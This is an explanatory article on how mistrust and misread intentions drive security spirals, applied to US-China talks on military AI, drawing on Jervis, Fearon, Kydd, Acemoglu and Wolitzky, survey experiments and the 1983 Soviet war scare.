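# Mistrust between great powers and military AI: misread intentions, overreaction and the US-China talks

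## What do mistrust, misread intentions and military AI governance mean?

No government can directly observe what another intends. A great power that distrusts a rival tends to read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, such as arms buildups and nearby patrols or exercises, and to respond with more force or arms than those acts called for. Historians and political scientists have studied this tendency since the early 1950s. It matters more now that armed forces are building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, sensors and command systems. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, have begun to discuss limits on this technology. Military AI governance consists of these limits and the talks and technical practices around them.

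In a hypothetical incident, an uncrewed patrol boat from one navy rams another navy's frigate at night, in a strait that both countries claim, and kills two sailors. The frigate's government has a video, some wreckage with a serial number and a few hours to decide how to respond. A commander may have ordered the ramming, the boat's navigation software may have failed, or a third country may have hacked the control link and steered the boat.

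A fault of this kind is quite possible. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another had hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error. Because all the boats were American, nobody had to work out whether an enemy had acted deliberately.

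In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution paper, Melanie Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The cause lies in the initiation phase. It may be a technical failure, such as an error in the AI model that engineers can find, an error they cannot find, or a signal distorted by natural conditions. It may also be a government's use of the system, whether intended by leaders, accidental or unauthorized. The other state sees only the action, such as a boat hitting a ship, and has to infer the cause.

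### The terms, applied to the collision

*Attribution of an attack* means establishing who carried it out. The serial number shows who owned the boat, but not who was steering it. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2024) point out that a defender may not know which adversary struck, or even whether an attack took place. They describe a model by Baliga and colleagues in which one defender faces several potential attackers and receives only an uncertain signal of who is responsible. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it more readily after any incident and blames the others less. The defender then needs a stronger reason to retaliate against the others, so they can attack with less risk. Similarly, a third country that hijacks the boat is less likely to be punished if the frigate's government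 already regards the boat's owner as the most likely aggressor.

Even if investigators prove that the other navy controlled the boat throughout, they still do not know why it hit the frigate. *Misattribution of intentions* means reading a hostile purpose into an act that had another cause, such as fear, error or routine. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a junior Athenian commander acts more aggressively than Athens's leaders want, and Sparta takes the act for Athenian policy. They use *misunderstanding* only for a state's uncertainty about how the other side has read its conduct. The boat's owner might assume that everyone could see the collision was a malfunction, and would then regard the enemy warships that arrive the next morning as an unprovoked threat.

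*Mistrust*, a state's belief that a rival would probably exploit its restraint, often tips a government towards the hostile reading. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines it in almost the same way, as a belief that the other side prefers to exploit one's cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the word more broadly, for any uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. On the narrower definition, mistrust is a judgement about the rival, and it can be correct because some rivals do exploit restraint.

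An *overreaction* is a larger response than the act would have warranted if the responding state had known its cause. Sinking the boat's mother ship would be an overreaction to a software fault, but some governments would think it a proportionate response to a deliberate killing. So nobody can be sure at the time whether a response is excessive, and the opposite mistake of ignoring a real attack is also dangerous.

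*Inadvertent escalation* happens when a conflict grows because one side did not foresee how the other would read its acts. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a report from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A study by the US research organisation RAND, as summarised in Small Wars Journal, separates inadvertent escalation from deliberate and accidental escalation. An admiral who orders a ship to ram another escalates deliberately, while escalation caused by a malfunction is accidental. Inadvertent escalation starts with an order that the person giving it thinks is harmless. For example, a government might jam all radio traffic in a strait to protect its sailors, and the jamming might also cut off a radar that a rival relies on for missile warning. The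 rival may then prepare for an attack that nobody has planned.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. But authorisation does not rule out error, because a government can misread a collision and still approve its response through the proper channels.

### The security dilemma

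Mistrust can grow even between states that want only to be safe. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard definition of the problem: many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make others less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless measures. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis agrees that the fleet was an instrument against Britain, but he thinks the British often overlooked how much their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

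Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the predicament into two decisions. A government has to interpret its rival's military preparations as defensive or offensive, and then has to choose between deterring the rival and reassuring it. If it confronts a rival that meant no harm, it creates hostility that neither side wanted. If it reassures a rival that did mean harm, it exposes itself to coercion. (Where a government has concluded that the other side is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler no longer speak of a dilemma at all, but of a strategic challenge.)

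Inspecting a rival's weapons rarely shows whether its intentions are defensive, because few weapons serve only one purpose. The George W. Bush administration presented missile defence as protection against limited attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics answered that the United States could one day combine it with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike. Uncrewed boats raise the same doubt, since a fleet that can watch a strait can probably also help close it. A spiral develops when each side's response confirms the other's fears.

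### Why states cannot simply ask

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states cannot resolve uncertainty about each other's intentions just by asking, because they have incentives to misrepresent themselves. They exaggerate their resolve in order to win concessions, and they conceal capabilities that a rival could counter if it knew about them. Fearon uses this to explain why German leaders in July 1914 did not just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

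Fearon uses a simple model to show why talk alone changes nothing when a state has reason to bluff. State A is about to seize part of something in dispute but does not know how much state B will tolerate before fighting. B may first announce what it considers vital. If a firm announcement would make A take less, B would make one whether or not it was willing to fight. A understands this and ignores what B says, so the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement. A can learn from B's words when saying them has consequences that a bluffing state would hesitate to accept.

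The events of 1914 fit this pattern. On 18 July, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, as Fearon recounts, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not accept military action against Serbia. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking London directly about Britain's attitude to a war because he feared that revealing how strongly Germany supported Austria would make Germany look like the aggressor.

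In the strait, the boat's owner would blame the software whether or not it was at fault. The owner could offer the boat's logs and code as proof, but Colin Kahl, an American participant in the exchange that Sisson opened, observes that the transparency needed to build confidence can expose weaknesses and raise fears of espionage. With some faults, the owner may not know the cause either. Even a sincere answer is reliable only for a limited time because, as Jervis notes, leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors.

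### What military AI covers

Military AI is largely software that armed forces build into other equipment, from sensors to command systems. Some applications are much closer to the use of force than others.

| Use | What the software does | Possible part in the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts and interprets images, radar tracks and intercepted signals | Flags the boat's course as unusual |
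| Decision support | Compares courses of action for a commander | Ranks possible replies |
| Targeting | Identifies targets and recommends them | Proposes a strike on the boat's base |
| Autonomous vehicles | Steer themselves, and in some designs select targets | Steers the boat |
| Cyber operations | Finds weaknesses in networks, to exploit or repair them | Helps an intruder take over the control link |
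| Support to nuclear command | Processes warning data for the people who decide | Assesses whether a larger attack is under way |

Nuclear command and control, mentioned in the last row, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) adds the routine office work of armed forces to the list of uses. Countries have already deployed AI on battlefields from Ukraine to Gaza to process information and identify targets, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

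The word "drone" covers machines with very different degrees of autonomy. The Ukrainian sea drones that have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

Most proposals for limits are based on *human control*, the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given military decision. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop". Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings exchange, wants one of the first two arrangements for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would allow some surveillance and logistics systems to run with less supervision. He also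 warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene. How much a pledge of human control means therefore depends on how much time and information the person has.

### What forms governance takes

A government can start governing military AI by setting policy for its own forces. It can adopt or drop such a policy quickly because it doesn't need other governments' consent. In 2024, War on the Rocks reported that the Biden administration had ordered a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, while the Trump campaign was already promising to rescind the underlying executive order.

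A political declaration is a joint pledge by states that has no legal force. The United States has gathered like-minded countries behind one on military AI. It launched the declaration during a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and surprised the organisers, according to the European Leadership Network. The summit's own document, a Call to Action, does not mention the American declaration, apparently to keep the endorsement of states such as China.

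Bilateral talks can produce shared statements, hotlines and other confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. Lonergan distinguishes these measures from arms control because they do not limit what a country builds or include verification. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

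The United States and China even use different names for their dialogue. The White House announced talks on "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's term since September 2026 for artificial intelligence in general, while China's State Council wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A reader who took "SI" in its older sense, a machine far more capable than any human, would misjudge the scope of the talks. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had earlier run into vocabulary problems in their Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. The introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could tell precisely what the other meant.

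United Nations General Assembly resolutions let many states record a common position, but they don't create legal obligations, as a treaty does for the states that join it. Xiao Qian (2025), another Chinese participant in the Brookings exchange, recalls that the United States and China each cosponsored a resolution on AI in 2024. Both resolutions concerned civilian uses. Xiao notes that there is no unified, binding international treaty on AI, and regards that gap as one element of a security dilemma between China and the United States.

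### Why the United States and China, and where Russia comes in

Sisson argues that the United States and China have a special responsibility for the military uses of AI because they lead the world in developing and spreading it. A commentary published on China-US Focus makes the same argument, citing their combined weight in AI and military power. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their forces might collide over Taiwan. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recount that at a security conference in Singapore in 2022, the US defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister each insisted that the other side was changing the status quo there.

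Military AI is now part of that quarrel. US military leaders say they need swarms of autonomous drones to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, Reuters reported. But in June 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules* quoted an unnamed senior Chinese officer who complained that the United States was putting AI into weapons as quickly and extensively as possible, bringing more risk to the world. China has nevertheless recognised that both sides share a risk, warning in an official 2021 position paper, which Lonergan cites, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and undermine mutual trust.

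According to Tate Nurkin and Margarita Konaev's *Eye to eye in AI* (2022), Russia was developing military AI to a lesser extent than China. Russia matters here more because of its nuclear arsenal and the war in Ukraine, where both armies have had to adapt to drones at sea and on land. HCSS focuses mainly on Russia in its scenarios of unintentional escalation, but allows that NATO could also trigger it. Lonergan uses Cold War confidence-building measures between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for judging what Washington and Beijing might achieve.

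## How does mistrust turn a defensive step into a spiral?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how a government that mistakes a rival's defensive step for a threat can set off a spiral. He also described the opposite danger, in which a government mistakes an aggressor for a frightened neighbour and gives way. In both cases the government misjudges how its own conduct will affect the other side, but the remedy for one mistake makes the other worse.

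### Two models with opposite advice

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of 2017 teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares the two models. In the *spiral model*, a government threatens or punishes a rival because it expects the rival to behave better. The rival becomes angry or afraid, and widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first government decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more. This can lead to war even between two states with only minor differences.

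In the *deterrence model*, the trouble starts when a state receives a concession, concludes that its threats worked, and makes new demands. When the other side finally decides to resist, the demanding state dismisses the warning and goes too far. Someone who believes the spiral model would therefore conciliate a rival, while someone who believes the deterrence model would stand firm.

The better advice depends on the rival. A state that knows it is the aggressor will see any concession as weakness. But some states sincerely believe their unjust claims are just, and according to the notes, appeasing them may be safer than confronting them. The rival's demands also matter, because some concessions, such as territory or resources, make it easier for the rival to take more later.

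A government has to know its rival's intentions before it can apply these tests. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, saw this problem in the Cold War debate between spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence. He thought they disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted, not about morality or method. The spiral theorists assumed that Moscow was acting out of fear of the West, and he complained that they offered little or no evidence for this.

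### The biases that feed a spiral

Jervis proposed fourteen hypotheses about how officials misread other states. The most basic is that they fit new information into what they already believe, especially when it is ambiguous. He did not think this was foolish, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and scientists also keep a well-supported theory despite one odd result. He observed that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted Hitler's moves into his existing beliefs, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be right.

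Officials also tend to see a rival as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and blunders inside their own government, but they see only what the rival does, so they look for a plan behind it. After the drone boat collided with the frigate, the frigate's government would be inclined to suspect that the rival had ordered it, even though a software fault was the cause.

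A government that isn't hiding its aims tends to assume that everyone can see them. If it knows that its new weapons are defensive, it thinks a rival's alarm is feigned. Jervis adds that officials usually credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, but blame the rival's character when it does something they dislike, and rarely consider that the rival may be afraid of them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a government that thinks this way believes the other side knows it is in the wrong and will back down if challenged.

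Jervis suspected that false alarms about aggression are more common than failures to notice it. Parts of any bureaucracy see suspicion as their job, and officials often feel that assuming the worst is the safe choice. He did not conclude that they should always correct for this, because a government may reasonably fear the consequences of trusting an aggressor more than those of a needless arms race.

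### What one drone fleet should do to a belief

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, can distinguish reasonable suspicion from mistaken suspicion. In a hypothetical case, a government puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 0.2. The rival then fields a fleet of armed drones. A hostile state would do so with probability 0.9, and a defensive state, which might want drones to guard its coast, with probability 0.6.

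Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would be hostile, and 18 of those would field drones. The other 80 would be defensive, and 48 of them would field drones too. So 18 of the 66 drone owners are hostile, which is 0.27. As a formula:

P(hostile, given the fleet) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.27

A government that started at 0.6 would end at 0.69. Both governments would become more suspicious without either making a mistake. They would still disagree about the rival after seeing the same fleet because they disagreed before.

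A third government starts with an estimate of 0.2 but wrongly believes that the probability of a defensive state buying such a fleet is only 0.2. By its count, 16 defensive states have drones instead of 48, so its estimate jumps to 0.53. This is an example of an error Jervis described, in which people overlook that evidence which fits their fears may fit another explanation almost as well.

Evidence that fits both explanations equally should not change the estimate. If defensive states also fielded such fleets with probability 0.9, the estimate would stay at 0.2. The political scientist Charles Glaser makes this point in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Jervis had written that states often cannot infer motives from a rival's forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser agrees that assuming the worst would increase hostility, but calls the inference logically flawed because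 a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate.

### When restraint stops paying

A small change in belief may leave policy unchanged or reverse it. Andrew Kydd's work on trust helps to show when each happens. He modelled states that are unsure whether a rival wants only security, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky restate the model in a simple form.

Suppose two governments each choose whether to build more weapons or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 0. A government that builds alone gets 2, and one that shows restraint alone gets −2. These payoffs describe a defensive government, which prefers mutual restraint even to having an advantage but fears being the only one to hold back.

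If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average, and building is worth 2p. The two values are equal when p is 2/3. Below that level of trust, a government that wants only security does better by building.

The table applies this threshold to the drone fleet, on the assumption that a hostile rival will always build in the next round and a defensive one will show restraint.

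| Belief before the fleet that the rival is hostile | Assumed chance that a defensive state fields such a fleet | Belief afterwards | Expected chance of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Restrain |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Build |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Build |

The first and third governments start with the same fears, see the same fleet and have the same payoffs. Of the two, only the third builds its own fleet, because it misjudges how defensive states behave. If the rival is defensive, building is an overreaction, and the rival must then interpret the new fleet.

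Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a state can end up in conflict even if everyone knows it is peaceful. If it distrusts its rival too much, it will build weapons, and the rival will expect this and build them as well.

### Suspicion without bias

A government can cross the threshold without misjudging anything. If the first government in the table sees a second fleet and treats it as new evidence as strong as the first, its estimate of hostility rises from 0.27 to 0.36. It now expects restraint with probability 0.64, just under two-thirds, so it starts to build.

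But the second fleet may be a response to the government's own purchases. In that case, a frightened defensive state would buy one almost as readily as a hostile state, so the purchase should hardly change the government's estimate of whether the other state is hostile. Officials who underestimate how much they frighten the other state will count its reaction as new proof of aggression.

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) argues that military buildups can increase fear even among rational, unbiased states. In his model, each state is unsure of the other's aims and of what the other believes about its own. The second uncertainty matters because a state that wants only security may build up its forces if it is frightened and refrain if it is not. A rival that does not know how frightened the state is cannot tell whether its buildup comes from fear or ambition.

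Glaser explains why this is enough to start a spiral. If the rival thinks the state may already feel secure, it has to allow that the new weapons serve another purpose. The state might be what Glaser calls "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. His 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Fear Factor," gives the example of the Obama administration's decision to move more forces to East Asia. China thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, so it saw the move as hostile.

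Some suspicion is therefore a sensible response to the evidence, and it can be correct. Jervis had made a similar argument against psychologists who treated Western distrust of Soviet proposals as a bias. He argued that anyone who believes a state is aggressive has good reason to be wary of its offers.

Not every spiral requires a misreading. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a tragic kind, in which a state knows that its defences will threaten others and provoke a response, but sees no other way to be safe. Other spirals come from blunders, when leaders overestimate how readily others give in to threats or fail to notice that they are injuring another state's interests. Better information might prevent the blunders, but it would help much less with the tragic kind, since both sides already understand what is happening.

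### How a small overreaction grows

The models so far concern a single decision or a few. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist whose main books on war appeared in 1960, after his death, used equations to study how two states' arms levels change together over time. For each state:

change in own arms = reaction rate × rival's arms − fatigue × own arms + grievance

The *reaction rate* is how strongly a state responds to each unit of its rival's arms. *Fatigue* is how strongly the cost of a state's existing arms slows its further arming. *Grievance* is the standing hostility that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If both states have the same three values and the reaction rate is below the fatigue, each state's arms stop growing at grievance / (fatigue − reaction rate).

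With fatigue and grievance both set at 1, a state that ignored its rival would settle at an arms level of 1. The table shows two states that react to each other, starting with no arms and adjusting once per round.

| Reaction rate on both sides | Level after 10 rounds | Level after 20 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | None; the arms keep growing |

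If 0.8 is the justified reaction to the rival's arms, 0.9 is an overreaction of one-eighth. When both states overreact by this much, the final level doubles from 5 to 10 each, because each state responds to the other's excess as well as to its original arms. When only one overreacts, its level rises to about 6.8 and its rival's to about 6.4. If both rates are above 1, there is no stable level.

These equations don't model anyone forming beliefs or changing policy. Poast (2021), in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, recalls that Richardson himself described such races as what "people would do if they did not stop to think", an idea that Jervis took up. The equations are therefore better for showing how sensitive an arms race can be than for predicting one. They also count all arms alike, whether coastal sensors or missiles.

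### Why a misreading can last

Even governments that stop to think can stay in a spiral if they don't know how the other side has read them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky first consider a case in which one state sees the other's move before responding. This can help peace, because the first state can't gain by building weapons alone if its rival will see them and match them. With the payoffs used above, the first state is better off showing restraint even when its trust is only 0.4.

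That advantage shrinks if the rival might mistake restraint for a buildup and respond as if it were one. A one-in-five chance of this mistake raises the trust required to one-half, and a two-in-five chance brings it back to two-thirds.

The game then repeats, with the two states taking turns to move first. Suppose state A acts peacefully but B sees a hostile act. B becomes more suspicious and responds harshly on its turn. If A knows about B's mistake, it can excuse the response and keep signalling peace until B reads the signals correctly. In this version, two peaceful states eventually learn to cooperate.

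Suppose state B mistakes a defensive step by state A for a hostile one and responds with hostility. If A doesn't know about the mistake, it sees only that B has turned hostile. A becomes suspicious and responds, which seems to confirm B's first impression. When misreadings are rare enough, a single one at the beginning can trap two peaceful states in conflict permanently, because an apparently hostile act is then stronger evidence of real hostility.

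In the model, if each government remembers only the other's latest move, conflicts eventually end, because both governments realise that an old conflict may have started by accident and reveals little about the rival. Later misreadings then start new conflicts. When misreadings are rarer, conflicts are fewer but longer, and the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero.

This result weakens one of Kydd's more reassuring conclusions. In his model of a single encounter, spirals between states that want only security make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for one encounter but not for a long relationship. Their own model is deliberately simplified, however, because it assumes that governments care only about the present round, so none will accept a loss now to repair relations later.

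### Costly signals

A government that wants to end a spiral has to show that it isn't hostile by doing something a hostile state would be unwilling to do. Such an act is called a *costly signal*. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that these signals can work when trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Using the payoffs above, suppose that two governments expect restraint from each other with probability 0.47, too little to cooperate in a single round. They play two rounds, and each will restrain in the second only if both did so in the first. A defensive government that restrains at the start risks losing 2, but if its rival restrains too, it can expect another 3 in the second round. Over both rounds, restraint is worth about 1.8 on average, against 0.9 for building from the start. Adding the second round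 lowers the level of trust at which restraint becomes worthwhile from two-thirds to one-third.

A hostile government could imitate this restraint and then exploit it. We assume that its payoffs match a defensive government's, except that it gets 4 from building alone and only 1 from mutual restraint, which it values less. At a trust of 0.47, imitation would bring it about 1.3 and building immediately about 1.9, so it builds, and the first round reveals which type each government is. If trust were above two-thirds, imitation would pay off, and restraint would no longer show that a government is defensive.

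How well a concession signals good intentions therefore depends on how much risk it carries. Kydd notes in the 1997 article that a concession without any military value is unconvincing, since an aggressive state would make it too. One that exposes a state to serious danger is persuasive, but few governments will dare to make it. A useful concession carries a risk somewhere between these two. He also finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially damaging, are more likely to signal good intentions by not building up arms.

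### What the models leave out

Most of these models divide states into those that want security and those that want to expand. In Foreign Affairs, Glaser argues that many states, probably including China and Russia, want both. A state needs strong forces to deter such a rival, but those forces also make the rival less secure and perhaps harder to deter. A costly signal is less attractive in this case, because a rival that also wants to expand may take advantage of restraint even if it believes the signal.

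The models also assume that governments would be content if they were sure of each other's aims. Glaser points out that China and the United States disagree about Taiwan's political status quo and about whether force is an acceptable way to change it. Understanding each other's aims correctly would not settle that dispute. Purely defensive weapons on the island would still alarm Beijing, because they could make Taiwan more willing to declare independence.

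Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, drop the simple trust model's assumption that both sides know what they stand to gain from striking first. In their model, two countries can be certain that both want only security, but each has a slightly imperfect estimate of whether military technology favours attack or defence. A country whose estimate clearly favours attack will not cooperate. A country whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence fears that the other's clearly favours attack, so it does not cooperate either. The same fear then spreads to countries with estimates still more favourable to defence, until none of them cooperates. In many versions of the model, letting the countries talk first makes no difference.

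This result assumes that refusing to cooperate is not too risky, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain of doubts as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions. Still, it suggests that uncertainty about a new weapon could do damage even between governments that trust each other's motives.

Scholars disagree about how easily states can escape the spiral. Jervis thought cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm and when mutual restraint brings large gains. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, distinguishes buildups that a state's situation requires from those that leave it worse off. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

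Most of the models have only two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. Jervis warned that findings about individual psychology should be applied to organisations only with great care, and Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that states can also misjudge the capabilities and intentions of third countries. Levy stresses that it is hard to identify a misperception and hard to show that it caused a war. The probabilities in the models are also uncertain, because researchers know relatively little about how often states mistake a peaceful act for an aggressive one, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge. They speculate that it happens more where military action is hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations.

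## Have governments misread each other's intentions in this way?

Models can show how a misreading might start a spiral, but not how often governments misread each other. Researchers have looked for evidence of misreading in survey experiments, which test how people in rival countries judge each other's actions, and in archives, which record what officials concluded at the time.

### Experiments in China and the United States

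*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, 2024) reports a survey experiment with members of the public in the United States and China. Scholars have often recommended perspective-taking, or trying to see a situation as the other side sees it, as a cure for the security dilemma, so the researchers tested whether it changed the policies that people preferred.

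The answers were consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the rival's perspective often moved people's preferences towards escalation. The effect depends on what a person already believes about the rival. An American who thinks China is acting out of fear may become more conciliatory after imagining its position, while one who thinks it is acting out of ambition may find new reasons to stand firm.

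*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a later reanalysis of Chinese and American survey data, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, a more hopeful result. Changes in how people saw the security dilemma explained only a limited part of this effect, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled. In *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a monograph on American and Chinese habits of judgement, Abbe also warns that using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperception carries risks.

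*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* describes an experiment that prompted respondents to consider four other things that theorists expect to calm a rivalry: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of them readily reduced the sense of threat between Americans and Chinese.

*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which people with a greater sense of their own state's power saw more threats. A survey of Russian elites and the text of American Cold War documents showed the same tendency. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs.

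These experiments mostly involve ordinary citizens, who do not decide how to respond to a rival's fleet. But in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. Advisers may not correct a leader's errors either. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. Still, a survey respondent who chooses escalation risks nothing, and has no access to the intelligence a government would have.

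### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study what evidence governments use to judge a rival's long-term aims. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

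The leaders in these cases often relied on their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, including their tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, did much to change his mind about Soviet intentions. Under the theory of costly signals, governments would instead study acts such as arms programmes, invasions and binding treaties, and ignore private assurances.

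Intelligence services relied mainly on counts of weapons, which they knew how to collect and track. This sometimes led to circular reasoning. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

Officials also disagreed about what a costly act meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's view of Moscow, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not revise his view of Soviet aims even after Gorbachev made costly concessions. A signal that should distinguish hostile states from peaceful ones may therefore fail because its recipients have already made up their minds. Yarhi-Milo still gives costly signals some weight, since Gorbachev's concessions helped to persuade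 Reagan, who interpreted them in the light of their meetings.

She did not test whether any of these judgements were correct, and all three cases involve Western democracies assessing non-democratic rivals. Her study shows where misreadings can arise but does not measure how common they are.

### RYaN and Able Archer, 1983

In the early 1980s, the Soviet intelligence services searched for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. They called the project RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and part of it was a computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) describes the model and draws on hundreds of documents and interviews with American and British officials. The board, which advises the US president on intelligence, completed the review in secret, and the government declassified most of it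 in 2015.

The model held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. About 200 employees of the KGB, the Soviet security service, supplied the data. The model measured Soviet power against the combined power of the United States, which was set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the armed forces would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

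This calculation rested on KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so any relative Soviet decline looked like a growing danger of war. Because the calculation did not measure American intentions, a stagnant Soviet economy could raise the alarm without any change in American plans.

RYaN also required officers abroad to watch for preparations for an attack. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists indicators such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. In 1983, Moscow ordered KGB stations to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. According to the advisory board, the political officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was near, and two complained that Moscow was mistaken. Their station sent alarming reports anyway, to satisfy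 headquarters. These reports were not evidence of American plans, but a reader in Moscow who did not know why the officers had written them could easily take them as confirmation.

Other events added to the suspicion. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles, and the board thought Moscow may have seen them as a step towards a first strike. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had entered Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of KGB foreign intelligence told Erich Mielke, the East German security chief, that the Soviet authorities had been certain it was a spy flight and would not have fired if they had known it was carrying passengers. Soviet officials reportedly then concluded that the Reagan administration had engineered the incident to make sure the missile deployments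 went ahead.

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages of alert. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch it. Some Soviet air units in Central Europe stopped routine flying, moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter and kept aircraft on 30-minute alert.

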